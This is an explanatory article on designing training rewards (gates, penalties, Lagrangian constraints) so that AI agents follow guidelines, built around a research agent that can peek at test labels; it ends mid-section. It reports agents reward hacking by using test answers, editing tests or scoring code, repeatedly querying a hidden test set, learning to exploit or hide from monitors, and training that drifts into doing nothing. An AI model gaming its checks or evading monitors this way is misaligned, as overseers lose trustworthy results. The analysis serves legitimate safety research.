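# Gating, penalties and constraints: three ways to train an AI system to follow guidelines

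## Three ways to write a guideline into a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by having it try a task many times and using a scoring rule to rate each try. Developers use it on robots, driving software and, in recent years, the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. The score usually measures success at the task, but developers often also care how the system does it. For example, a warehouse robot should keep out of the aisle where people are working, and a coding agent should not edit the tests that grade its code. A rule about how the system may do a task is called a guideline.

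A developer can write a guideline into the training reward in three main ways. A gate gives zero reward to any attempt that breaks a guideline. A penalty lowers the reward each time the system breaks a guideline. A constraint makes training seek the highest reward possible while keeping breaches under a stated limit.

### Rewarding the result and rewarding the route

Training changes the policy, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines as a mapping from each situation to a probability for each available action. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or word fragment. An attempt, which many papers call a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete try at a task. The scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then updates the policy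 to make the actions in high-scoring attempts a little more probable and those in low-scoring attempts a little less. Over many rounds, the policy does more of whatever the scoring rule rewards, including exploiting any loopholes in the rule, which researchers call reward hacking.

A reward can depend only on the outcome, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, or on the steps that led to it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve such problems, describes both. Under outcome supervision, the model gets one reward at the end of each answer. Under process supervision, a second model scores every reasoning step, and each word's credit is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow.

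A pure outcome reward cannot enforce a guideline, because it scores two attempts the same if they reach the same result by different routes. Gates, penalties and constraints usually add a check on the route, but what the check finds goes into a single number for the whole attempt. *Steering RL Training*, a write-up of experiments on a small coding model, points out that a model trained this way gets no direct information about which part of its output lowered the reward, so it has to learn the pattern over many attempts.

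### A research agent and its test data

An AI agent that does machine-learning research might be asked to train a model and report the model's accuracy. Accuracy is meaningful only when measured on data that wasn't used to build the model, so researchers hold some data back as a test set. The guideline is that the agent must not use the test answers to build or choose its model. The agent can easily break this guideline when the files are in its workspace, and doing so raises the reported accuracy. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) calls this train/test leakage, which occurs when the training procedure reads held-out test data or any file that reveals it.

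Current agents do break rules like this one. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. The agents could see the test answers, but their instructions forbade using them except through the official scoring program. AI judges classified the final submission as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. Adding a warning against leakage and similar shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. This suggests that writing the rule into the prompt is not enough, although the study tested finished models rather than models in training.

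Atinafu and Cohen recorded no leakage attempts when their agents worked without a script. But those agents ran on much weaker models, and they tried to alter the scoring code in half of the episodes.

A developer also has to decide what counts as a violation. On one *BAITBENCH* task, the agents often read the test answers, and the judges had instructions to count this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution relied on it. A rule against reading the answers at all would also flag attempts that read them but didn't use them.

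### Gate, penalty, constraint

Let R be the task reward of one attempt and c the number of violations flagged in it. The gate pays

reward = R if c = 0, and 0 otherwise.

One violation costs as much as ten, and no amount of task success makes up for it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, give the natural argument for something this blunt. They train language models to forecast past events without using knowledge from after a cutoff date, and a single leaked fact makes the forecast worthless as a test, so they see no point in trading leaks against accuracy. (Their own gate acts on a whole group of attempts: one leak anywhere in the group, and every attempt in it earns reward only for leaking less.)

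"Gating" also covers other arrangements. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, a response can earn rewards for good behaviour only if it is correct. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the task reward by a brevity factor and shows that, when the task reward is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to applying the factor only to correct answers. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) combines a gate with penalties. It trains a model to commit to a plan before it answers, and gives +2 for a correct plan with a safe answer, −0.5 for a safe answer with a wrong plan, and −2 for a correct plan with an unsafe answer.

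The plain penalty pays

reward = R − P × c,

where P is a fixed number that the developer picks. It works as a price. A second violation costs as much again as the first, and a large enough R can make a violation worth its price. How large P must be to deter depends on what the violation gains and how often it goes unnoticed. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to models that control robots, objects to fixed penalties on the ground that the balance between reward and safety then hangs on a weight someone chose by hand.

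The constrained design replaces the price with a quantity. It treats c as a cost, kept separate from the reward, and sets a budget d:

maximise expected R, subject to expected c ≤ d.

The usual way to solve this, the Lagrangian method, is to train on R − m × c, where m is a multiplier that moves during training. After each batch of attempts the algorithm compares the average measured cost with the budget and sets

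m ← max(0, m + step × (measured c − d)).

The multiplier m rises when a batch's average violation cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. It never goes below zero, because a negative multiplier would reward violations. *SafeDojo* uses a budget of 0.2 and a step of 0.05, so a batch with an average cost of 0.5 raises m by 0.015, and one with an average cost of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005.

At any one moment, the constrained design is a penalty with P = m, but the developer chooses d instead of P. Choosing P requires guessing how the policy will respond to a penalty of that size, while d limits violations directly. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the budget easy to interpret by scoring each attempt 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. A budget of 0.01 then allows one violating attempt in a hundred.

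A sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a limit on expected cost is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha and colleagues trace CMDPs to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, as do Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Altman showed that finite CMDPs have an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to choose between actions at random to meet its limits exactly.

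The limit applies to an average, so a policy that violates badly in one attempt and behaves in the next ninety-nine can be within budget, which the gate would never allow. Wachi and colleagues catalogue stricter versions, up to a requirement that the cost stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. Setting d to zero in the ordinary version comes closer to that, but m then rises with every flagged violation and never falls, because measured cost is never negative.

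### From reward to update

Most of the recent language-model experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO does not use the raw reward. The model makes several attempts at the same task (64 per question in that paper), and the algorithm computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more probable and a negative one makes them less so.

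With a gate, a reward of zero can mean either a violation or an honest failure, which is an attempt that followed the guidelines but did not solve the task. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each of the others. (The exact values depend on the convention used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.) If one of the zeros is a gated violation and the other two are honest failures, the update discourages all three equally.

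If all four attempts earn 0, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. A gate makes such groups more common because it turns some successes into zeros. *What Broke & Why* warns that if almost every attempt fails its correctness gate, the terms behind the gate never reach the policy. Rare successes get large updates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies advantages when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when four of the eight succeed.

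Unlike the gate, a penalty gives a training signal in a group with no successes. Suppose four attempts fail and one of them has a flagged violation, so that the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −P. The violating attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each, so training encourages those three even though they failed. The size of P has no effect in this group because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so penalties of 0.1 and 10 produce the same update.

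The same arithmetic would weaken the effect of a multiplier, so Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and the cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards. *SafeDojo* follows their method.

### The monitor, its errors, and screening

So far c has stood for flagged violations. The flags come from a monitor, which can be any program, classifier or model that inspects attempts during training. Atinafu and Cohen use a program that logs every file the agent's code opens. Cheating by the research agent can also be detected without seeing how it got the test labels. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) randomly flips 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an agent that reports accuracy well above what honest work could reach has probably peeked at them. For behaviour that no simple program can detect, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking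 During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses either a second language model as a judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations.

A monitor's recall is the share of violations it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent attempts it flags. Judges and probes return a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which an attempt is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Wong and colleagues mostly set theirs for a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, if 20 of 1,000 attempts contain a violation, a monitor with 80% recall flags 16 violations and 49 innocent attempts. About three quarters of the sanctions therefore fall on innocent attempts.

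In the constrained design, if the monitor has a 5% false positive rate, even a policy that never violates the guideline has a measured violation rate of about 5%. If the limit is 1%, the multiplier keeps rising, and the policy can lower its measured rate only by avoiding the innocent behaviour that triggers the monitor.

Screening is a milder fourth option. The trainer drops flagged attempts from the update, so they are neither rewarded nor penalized. Under a gate in GRPO, a flagged attempt instead gets zero reward, which counts against it if another attempt in the group succeeds. *Steering RL Training* compared screening with a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, and Wong and colleagues later made the same comparison in more detail.

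The table gives the reward for one attempt, assuming that success at the task is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and an attempt that violates the guideline does so only once.

| Design | Honest success | Honest failure | Flagged violation, task solved | Flagged violation, task failed | Missed violation, task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 − P | −P | 1 |
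| Constraint | 1 | 0 | 1 − m | −m | 1 |
| Screening | 1 | 0 | dropped | dropped | 1 |

With P = 1, the gate and the penalty give the same reward for a violation that solves the task. They differ only when the violating attempt also fails or breaks more than one rule. In the last column, all four designs reward a violation that the monitor misses as much as honest success.

The choice between the designs depends on three questions. The first is how much learning signal the design leaves, since a policy that receives only zero rewards will learn neither the task nor the guideline. The second is whether hiding violations can increase the reward. A policy can earn more reward by violating the guideline less or by getting flagged less, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. The third is what risks the trained system takes. It may do nothing useful because any attempt might be penalized,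 or it may learn to commit as many violations as its budget permits.

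## A worked example: a research agent that can look at its test data

Suppose the research agent gets a prediction task with a target accuracy. It can build its model honestly, cheat by using the test answers, or do nothing. The probabilities in this example are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that called the official scoring service 128 times, trying different cut-offs for its classifier and keeping the ones that did best on the hidden test set. The judge that reviewed the work marked it as valid.

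In the example, an attempt that reaches the target earns 1 and any other attempt earns 0. Four probabilities settle the rest:

- q is the chance that honest work reaches the target: 0.6 on an easy task and 0.05 on a hard one.
- s is the chance that cheating reaches it: 0.9 on both tasks.
- p is the chance that the monitor flags an attempt that cheats: 0.9.
- f is the chance that the monitor flags an honest attempt: 0.05.

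Doing nothing earns 0 and never triggers the monitor. The monitor is as likely to flag a failed attempt as a successful one. Without any sanction, cheating earns more than honest work, with 0.9 versus 0.6 on the easy task and 0.9 versus 0.05 on the hard one.

### The gate on an easy task and on a hard one

Under a gate, an attempt earns its reward only if it succeeds and the monitor does not flag it. On average, honest work therefore earns (1 − f)q and cheating earns (1 − p)s.

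On the easy task that comes to 0.57 for honest work and 0.09 for cheating. On the hard task honest work is worth 0.0475, and cheating is still worth 0.09. The same gate with the same monitor makes honesty about six times as profitable as cheating on one task and about half as profitable on the other. The break-even point is

q = (1 − p)s / (1 − f),

or about 0.095. If honest work succeeds less often than that, the gate pays the agent to cheat.

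The developer can't make the gate harsher, because it already removes the whole reward. Their only option is to raise p by improving the monitor, which would have to catch about 95% of cheating attempts on the hard task before honesty earned a higher expected reward than cheating. But an agent that learns to hide its cheating lowers p.

Wong and colleagues found the same link between difficulty and cheating in a small coding model that could overwrite its own tests. When the model trained on problems it could solve 49% of the time, 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in cheating. When it trained on problems it could solve 20% of the time, all of the unmonitored runs did. Those runs had no gate, but the model faced a similar choice, in which the shortcut became more attractive as honest work earned less reward.

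A gate does have one useful property here. No attempt can earn less than zero, so honest work is never worse than doing nothing.

### The range of workable penalties

Under a penalty P, honest work is worth q − fP and cheating is worth s − pP. Take P = 2. On the easy task, honest work is worth 0.5 and cheating −0.9, so honest work is the better option, as the developer wants. On the hard task, honest work is worth −0.05, cheating −0.9 and doing nothing 0. The penalty still deters cheating, but the expected penalty from false flags exceeds the expected reward from honest work's rare successes, so the agent does best by doing nothing.

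A workable penalty has to be large enough that honest work beats cheating:

q − fP > s − pP, which gives P > (s − q)/(p − f).

It also has to be small enough that honest work beats doing nothing:

q − fP > 0, which gives P < q/f.

| Task | Monitor | Lower limit on P | Upper limit on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | p = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Hard | p = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 1 | 1 (no workable P) |
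| Hard | p = 1, f = 0.05 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Hard | p = 0.9, f = 0.01 | 0.96 | 5 |

On the hard task the two limits meet at 1, so no penalty works. A monitor that caught every cheat would barely help, allowing only penalties between 0.89 and 1. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% would allow penalties between about 0.96 and 5. Rearranging the two limits shows that a workable penalty exists only if f/p is smaller than q/s. When honest work rarely succeeds, q/s is tiny, so the developer needs a monitor that almost never flags innocent attempts.

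A training run usually uses one P for both easy and hard tasks, so P has to fall inside the range for every task. A developer could instead drop the hardest tasks, or estimate q for each task and set P separately.

Economists derived nearly the same condition for fines. In the model in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a person breaks the law if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection and by one minus the sum of the rates of mistaken acquittal and mistaken conviction. Mistaken convictions weaken deterrence because someone who may have to pay anyway saves less by obeying. A higher fine can restore the deterrent, but it also discourages people from taking part in the activity at all. Polinsky and Shavell mention a subsidy for taking part as a remedy.

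The equivalent subsidy for the research agent would be a small reward for each attempt. If that reward is 0.1 and P = 2, honest work on the hard task is worth 0.05 and cheating is worth −0.8, so honest work beats both cheating and doing nothing. But an agent that hands in an empty script would collect the 0.1 without risking a flag, and would do better than the honest agent. The subsidy therefore works only if the developer can tell real attempts from fake ones.

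Wong and colleagues did a similar calculation for a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random. On their reward scale, which differs from the one here, cheating would earn 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The model's performance after training was consistent with that comparison. The model did worse against real monitors of similar accuracy, because their errors had patterns that it could learn to exploit.

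*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties with a detector that makes no such errors. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles by filling in a code file, and they can cheat by editing either the puzzle or the test. The detector catches every edit by comparing the files before and after. A detected cheat still earned 1 − P, with P set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. With p = 1, f = 0 and a cheat that always passes, the lower limit on P is 1 − q. A penalty of 0.75 is then enough once honest work succeeds 25% of the time, while a penalty of 0.25 requires a 75% success rate. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, larger penalties reduced it more, and honest performance kept improving. These results loosely fit the formula, since a similar model trained from a starting point without cheating examples reached an honest success rate of about 78%.

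Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about monitor errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, they study GRPO with a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. They find that these errors slow learning without changing where it ends up, as long as the checker's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. The average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is proportional to the difference between these rates, called Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, gives the same factor.

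The research agent's p − f is the same index applied to violations, and it is high, at 0.85. Errors still change what the agent learns, for two reasons that do not arise in Rad and colleagues' model. Cheating has its own gain, s − q, which the penalty must outweigh, and the agent can avoid all flags by doing nothing.

### How training slides into inaction

So far the agent has picked the best option separately for each task. Real training adjusts one set of parameters for all tasks at once, which can teach the agent to do nothing even on tasks where honest work would earn more reward.

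*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for language models that lose points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. A perfectly rational model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, which *TIAR* (2026) also derives, and about 0.82 for λ = 4.5.

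Che and colleagues prove that training can instead drive the model towards declining every question. They start with a model that answers nearly every question and loses points on average. Training makes it less likely to answer in general, including when it would be right, because the same parameters affect its responses to different questions. As answers become rare, the update that could restore them shrinks towards zero.

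Developers normally add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that holds the model near its starting point. The penalty should prevent this, but it weakens by the same factor as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one experiment had stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run on a larger model eventually recovered.

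Che and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary language model does not fully meet the proof's conditions. The proof also concerns wrong answers rather than broken guidelines. Still, a research agent with P = 2 and mostly hard tasks would start in much the same position, with a negative average reward that it could raise by doing less.

### A budget below the false positive rate

Under a constraint, false flags use up the budget. Suppose the cost is 1 for a flagged attempt and 0 otherwise, and the budget d is 0.01. If the agent works honestly on a share a of its tasks and does nothing on the rest, its measured cost is a × f, and it stays within budget only if

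a ≤ d/f = 0.2.

An agent that never cheats can therefore work on only a fifth of its tasks.

The multiplier m brings this about by rising until honest work has no net value. If all the tasks are easy, honest work is worth 0.6 − 0.05m, which stays positive until m reaches 12. At that point trying and not trying are worth the same, and a policy that chooses between them at random can meet the budget exactly. If all the tasks are hard, m only has to reach 1. Cheating is also worth zero at that value, so the agent can earn an average of 0.01 within its budget either by working honestly on a fifth of its tasks or by cheating on one in ninety. In a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the best policy gives up the hard ones first, because easy tasks yield twelve times as much reward per expected flag.

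A policy may also reduce false flags in a less drastic way. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people take more care than is worthwhile when a court might wrongly find them at fault. The research agent might likewise stop opening any file with "test" in its name, including files it needs.

Raising the budget above f removes the pressure towards inaction but leaves room for cheating. With d = 0.1, the agent can cheat on about 6% of its tasks and work honestly on the others. It gains most by cheating on the hard tasks, where cheating adds 0.85 to the expected reward, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. The developer needs a good estimate of f to choose d well.

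### One group of eight attempts

Expected values describe where training should end up, but each update depends on the handful of attempts that GRPO compares. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one task: two honest successes, three honest failures, and three cheats that reach the target but get flagged.

The gate gives the two successes a reward of 1 and the other six attempts 0. For rewards with two levels, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage of a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. Each success here therefore gets √(6/2), or +1.73, and each of the other attempts gets −0.58, whether it was an honest failure or a cheat.

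With a penalty of 2, the flagged cheats earn −1, the honest failures earn 0 and the honest successes earn 1. The group mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.78. Honest failures are now slightly above average.

For the constrained design, suppose m has reached 2. Following Girgis and colleagues, the trainer first standardises task reward and cost separately. Five attempts reached the target, so each of those gets +0.77 for reward and the three failures get −1.29. Three attempts have a cost, so each of those gets +1.29 for cost and the other five get −0.77. The trainer then subtracts twice the cost figure from the reward figure. (Girgis and colleagues also scale the weights to add up to one, which would divide all three results by three.)

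| Attempts | Gate | Penalty, P = 2 | Constraint, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest successes | +1.73 | +1.44 | +2.32 |
| Three honest failures | −0.58 | +0.16 | +0.26 |
| Three flagged cheats | −0.58 | −1.12 | −1.81 |

The last two columns have the same proportions only because reward and cost both happen to split this group five to three.

The gate still provides some training signal against cheating in this group. The five honest attempts have an average advantage of +0.35, compared with −0.58 for the cheats. Under the penalty, the averages are +0.67 and −1.12, so the gap is about twice as wide. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but the gate still gives honest failures and cheats the same advantage in those variants. By the formula in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), successes would then get +0.75 and all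 other attempts −0.25.

*TruthRL* (2025) shows how much this can matter, in a study of models that may answer "I don't know". Training with a two-level reward, which scored that answer the same as a wrong one, soon reduced its use almost to zero, but models kept using it when the reward had a middle level for it. An honest failure under a gate is in the same position as "I don't know" under the two-level reward.

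If the two honest successes were honest failures instead, the gate would give all eight attempts 0. A group with identical rewards produces no reward-driven update, "even if every response is unsafe" (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). An agent that cheats and gets caught every time would therefore learn nothing from a gate. It would also learn nothing from a fixed penalty if all eight cheats reached the target and earned the same negative reward.

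In the group of five honest failures and three flagged cheats, a penalty of P = 2 gives the failures +0.77 and the cheats −1.29. Any P above 1 gives the same figures. At P = 1 the rewards are all zero, and below 1 the signs flip, because a flagged cheat that reaches the target still gets a higher reward than an honest failure. Training would then reinforce cheating that the monitor had caught. The constrained design has the same threshold at m = 1, so it can also reinforce flagged cheats in such groups early in training, while the multiplier m is still small.

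A missed cheat does more damage. If the group contains five honest failures, two flagged cheats and one missed cheat, the gate gives the missed cheat +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Such groups are common on the hard task, because a missed cheat is about twice as likely as an honest success that the monitor doesn't flag.

Standardising also interferes with penalties once the agent has become inactive. If seven attempts do nothing and one does something, that one's standardised reward is +2.65 if its original reward was positive and −2.65 if it was negative, whatever the size. Che and colleagues show that a designed penalty then acts as if it were 1. In their setting, a model with λ = 4.5 would learn to answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, although the developer had set the threshold at 82%.

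*KARL* (2026) describes a related problem at the start of training, which it calls an "abstention trap". In a group without any right answers, declining to answer always scores better than answering wrongly, so the model learns to decline before it has explored enough to find right answers.

### Several guidelines and rare successes

When a gate covers several guidelines, an attempt can earn reward only if it meets all of them. If there are ten guidelines and the agent meets each 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its attempts. On the easy task, its chance of earning any reward falls from 60% to 21%, even with a perfect monitor. The drop would be smaller if violations tended to occur together.

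False positives compound in the same way. If ten monitors each have a false positive rate of 5% and their errors are independent, only 60% of fully compliant attempts will pass all ten.

Penalties add up rather than multiply, but adding them still narrows the range of workable values for P. With ten monitors, honest work incurs an expected 10fP in false penalties, so the upper limit on P falls to a tenth of its earlier value. On the easy task it drops from 12 to 1.2, still above the lower limit of 0.35. On the hard task, even monitors with a false positive rate of 1% would put the upper limit at 0.5, well below the 0.96 needed to deter a single act of cheating.

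If only 5% of attempts earn a reward under a gate, all eight attempts in a group score zero with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. With ten guidelines on the hard task, the pass rate is about 1.7%, and the share of groups in which every attempt scores zero rises to 87%.

Larger groups help but take more computation. At a 5% pass rate, a group of 64 has no passing attempts less than 4% of the time, but it needs eight times as many attempts as a group of eight. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) gives an example from question answering. The reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and training with four attempts per question produced no useful signal. The total reward stayed at 0.2, the maximum for correct formatting alone. Rewarding partial word overlap instead solved the problem immediately.

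A penalty can act as partial credit for following guidelines. Unlike a gate, it distinguishes an attempt that breaks one rule from one that breaks three, so a group of attempts can provide information about compliance even if none of them complies fully.

No reward can reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the agent's samples. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO, a behaviour with zero initial probability stays at zero. So if the agent never solves the hard task honestly, penalties can teach it to stop cheating but not how to solve the task.

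### The price of a second violation

Once the monitor has flagged one violation, the gate has already removed all the reward, so it can't penalize further violations. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence, meaning that punishments should give people who have already broken one rule a reason not to do something worse. Stigler gives the example of a thief who, if he loses a hand for taking five dollars, might as well take 5,000. The term apparently comes from his *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), although Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century.

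Suppose the research agent opens the test answers by accident while looking for training data. It could still build its model without them. Under a gate, with a 90% chance that the monitor flags the file access, continuing honestly with the easy task is worth 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. Using the answers is worth 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, if doing so adds no further risk of a flag. Honesty was the better choice before the accident, but now it is the worse one. The agent would still have a reason to stop after reading the answers if a penalty counted reading and using them as two violations, or if it received a reward for admitting the accident.

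An imperfect monitor does give a gate a little marginal deterrence. Stigler points out that the chance of at least one conviction over n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with every offence. If the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each of two violations, the second lowers the agent's chance of escaping detection from 10% to 1%. That reduces its expected reward by about 0.08, whereas a penalty of 2 would reduce it by 1.8. However, violations in the same attempt are often not independent. The agent that called the scoring service 128 times made the calls from one short loop, so a monitor would catch either all of them or none.

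A flat penalty depends on the number of violations but not on how serious they are. Reading the test answers carries a penalty of P, and so does rewriting the scoring program, even though that could corrupt the results of every later experiment. The developer can set a different penalty for each violation, but false flags limit how far apart the penalties can be. Suppose that, on the hard task, the penalty is 1 for reading the answers and 3 for rewriting the scoring program, and a separate monitor for each has a false positive rate of 1%. Honest work then incurs an expected 0.04 in false penalties, just under the 0.05 that it earns. Raising the penalty for rewriting the scoring program to 5 would make doing nothing the better choice.

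A similar problem arises in law because punishments have a maximum. Polinsky and Shavell explain that making punishments rise steeply enough with harm may require punishments for minor offences that are too light to deter them.

Constraints can have the same weakness as gates. If the cost is 1 for any attempt with a violation and 0 otherwise, as in Girgis and colleagues' design, a second violation in the same attempt doesn't increase the cost. A cost that counts or weighs violations restores the incentive to avoid further ones, but the budget then no longer directly limits the share of attempts with a violation.

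Marginal deterrence matters less when the first violation already does all the damage. Zhang and Stadie gave this reason for a strict rule in forecasting. The research agent's case is similar. Once test answers have shaped its model, the reported accuracy is worthless, and using more answers does little further harm. Rewriting the scoring program is a separate harm, but a single gate over both rules treats the two violations alike.

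*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) concludes that the law should leave some very minor acts unpunished, and that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm. For the research agent, a minor act might be listing the contents of the test folder without opening a file. If the guideline forbids that too, a gate punishes it as severely as copying every answer.

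## Simulated control: what a limit on average violations permits

Most of the theory and testing of constrained training comes from control problems, in which an algorithm steers a simulated robot, vehicle or heating system step by step. A simulator can count every collision or overheated room exactly, so there are none of the missed violations and false flags that affected the research agent. The remaining question is which behaviour is best under the limit.

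### A game between the policy and the multiplier

Suppose a task has two options. A shortcut earns a reward of 1 and counts as one violation, while honest work earns 0.4 with no violation. The limit is an average of 0.1 violations per attempt. A policy that takes the shortcut in a share x of its attempts earns 0.4 + 0.6x on average and averages x violations per attempt. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the shortcut in a tenth of its attempts and earns an average of 0.46.

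The Lagrangian method treats this as a game. One player chooses the policy, the other chooses the multiplier m, and they pull the same number in opposite directions:

L = expected R − m × (expected c − d).

The policy player tries to raise L and the multiplier player tries to lower it. Suppose the policy player moves first. If its policy goes over budget, the multiplier player can make L as low as it likes by choosing a large enough m. If the policy stays within budget, the multiplier player can do no better than m = 0, and L equals the reward. So the policy player should pick the policy with the highest reward within the budget, which is the original constrained problem.

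Training uses the opposite order, because finding the best policy for a fixed m is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward R − m × c. The value of L under that best policy is the dual function of m, and Kushwaha and colleagues describe the method as a search for the m that minimizes it. In the example, the dual function is 1 − 0.9m when m is below 0.6, where always taking the shortcut is best, and 0.4 + 0.1m when m is above 0.6, where never taking it is best. Its lowest value is 0.46, at m = 0.6. This equals the best reward within the budget, so the difference between the two values, called the duality gap, is zero, and the order makes no difference.

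Whether there is a duality gap depends on whether the policy can randomise. If it had to do the same thing in every attempt, the most it could earn within the budget would be 0.4, while the minimum of the dual function would still be 0.46. Randomising between two policies averages their rewards and costs in the same proportions, which makes the values in between achievable. Kushwaha and colleagues give the general version for finite problems. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Reward and cost are then both weighted sums of those frequencies, so the CMDP becomes a linear programme, and linear programmes with a solution have no duality gap. Beyond finite problems, the usual reference is a 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues, which assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

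### Why a fixed penalty misses the target

In the example, a developer could not work out the right m once and use it as a fixed penalty, despite the zero duality gap. The best policy is to always take the shortcut if P is below 0.6 and never to take it if P is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, a policy scores the same however often it takes the shortcut, so the reward does not steer training towards taking it a tenth of the time.

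*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works through a similar two-action problem and reaches the same conclusion. Strong duality (the absence of a gap) guarantees only that the right policy is among those that tie for best under the right penalty. The other tied policies may break the limit or waste reward. Massiani and colleagues also point out that the set of tied policies does not depend on the budget. The critical penalty in the example is 0.6 whether the developer allows violations in 1% of attempts or in 50%.

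The example is extreme because it has only one kind of task. If an agent faces many tasks, and the shortcut gains more on some than on others, raising P first eliminates the shortcuts that gain the least, so the overall rate falls more gradually. A fixed penalty can then bring the rate close to the budget, but the developer has to find that penalty by trial and error, and find it again whenever the mix of tasks changes.

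A moving multiplier does reach the budget, but only as an average over successive policies. Suppose the trainer starts at m = 0 with a step of 0.05 and finds the best policy for the current m before each update. Every batch of pure shortcuts raises m by 0.05 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.045, so after 14 batches m reaches 0.63. The policy then switches to honest work, and m falls by 0.005 per batch until it drops below 0.6. From there, training repeats a cycle of one batch of shortcuts and nine batches of honest work. The shortcut rate over the cycle is exactly a tenth, as the theory predicts, but each policy takes the shortcut either always or never, and so will whichever one the developer deploys. To get a rate of a tenth in deployment, the developer would have to keep several policies and pick one at random for each attempt.

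Real policies change gradually, which softens the jumps but adds a delay. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how the multiplier trails the violations. It is still small when they begin, so they continue for a while, and it is still large after they end, so the policy stays too cautious. The result is an oscillation around the limit. Their remedy adds a second term while cost is above the budget:

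effective m = m + α × (excess cost) / (steepness of cost)².

Here α sets how much of the excess each correction aims to remove, and steepness is how fast cost changes with the policy's parameters. The term is small where cost changes sharply, because a strong correction there would overshoot. It drops to zero once the policy is back within budget, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that adding it does not change the candidate solutions of the original problem. They report that policies returned to safety faster than with other methods in simulated navigation and locomotion.

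Plain Lagrangian methods nevertheless did well in early tests. The best-known test bed is Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019 and in which simulated robots steer towards a goal among hazards. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) reports that simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or beat more sophisticated ones in the Safety Gym evaluation. According to Massiani and colleagues, one of the methods they beat was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which uses no multiplier and is instead designed to keep every update within the limit.

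### Budgets of zero and penalties that are large enough

A budget above zero permits violations. In the example, a policy that never takes the shortcut earns 0.06 less reward than the best policy within the budget, so constrained training will push it towards the shortcut until the policy takes it a tenth of the time.

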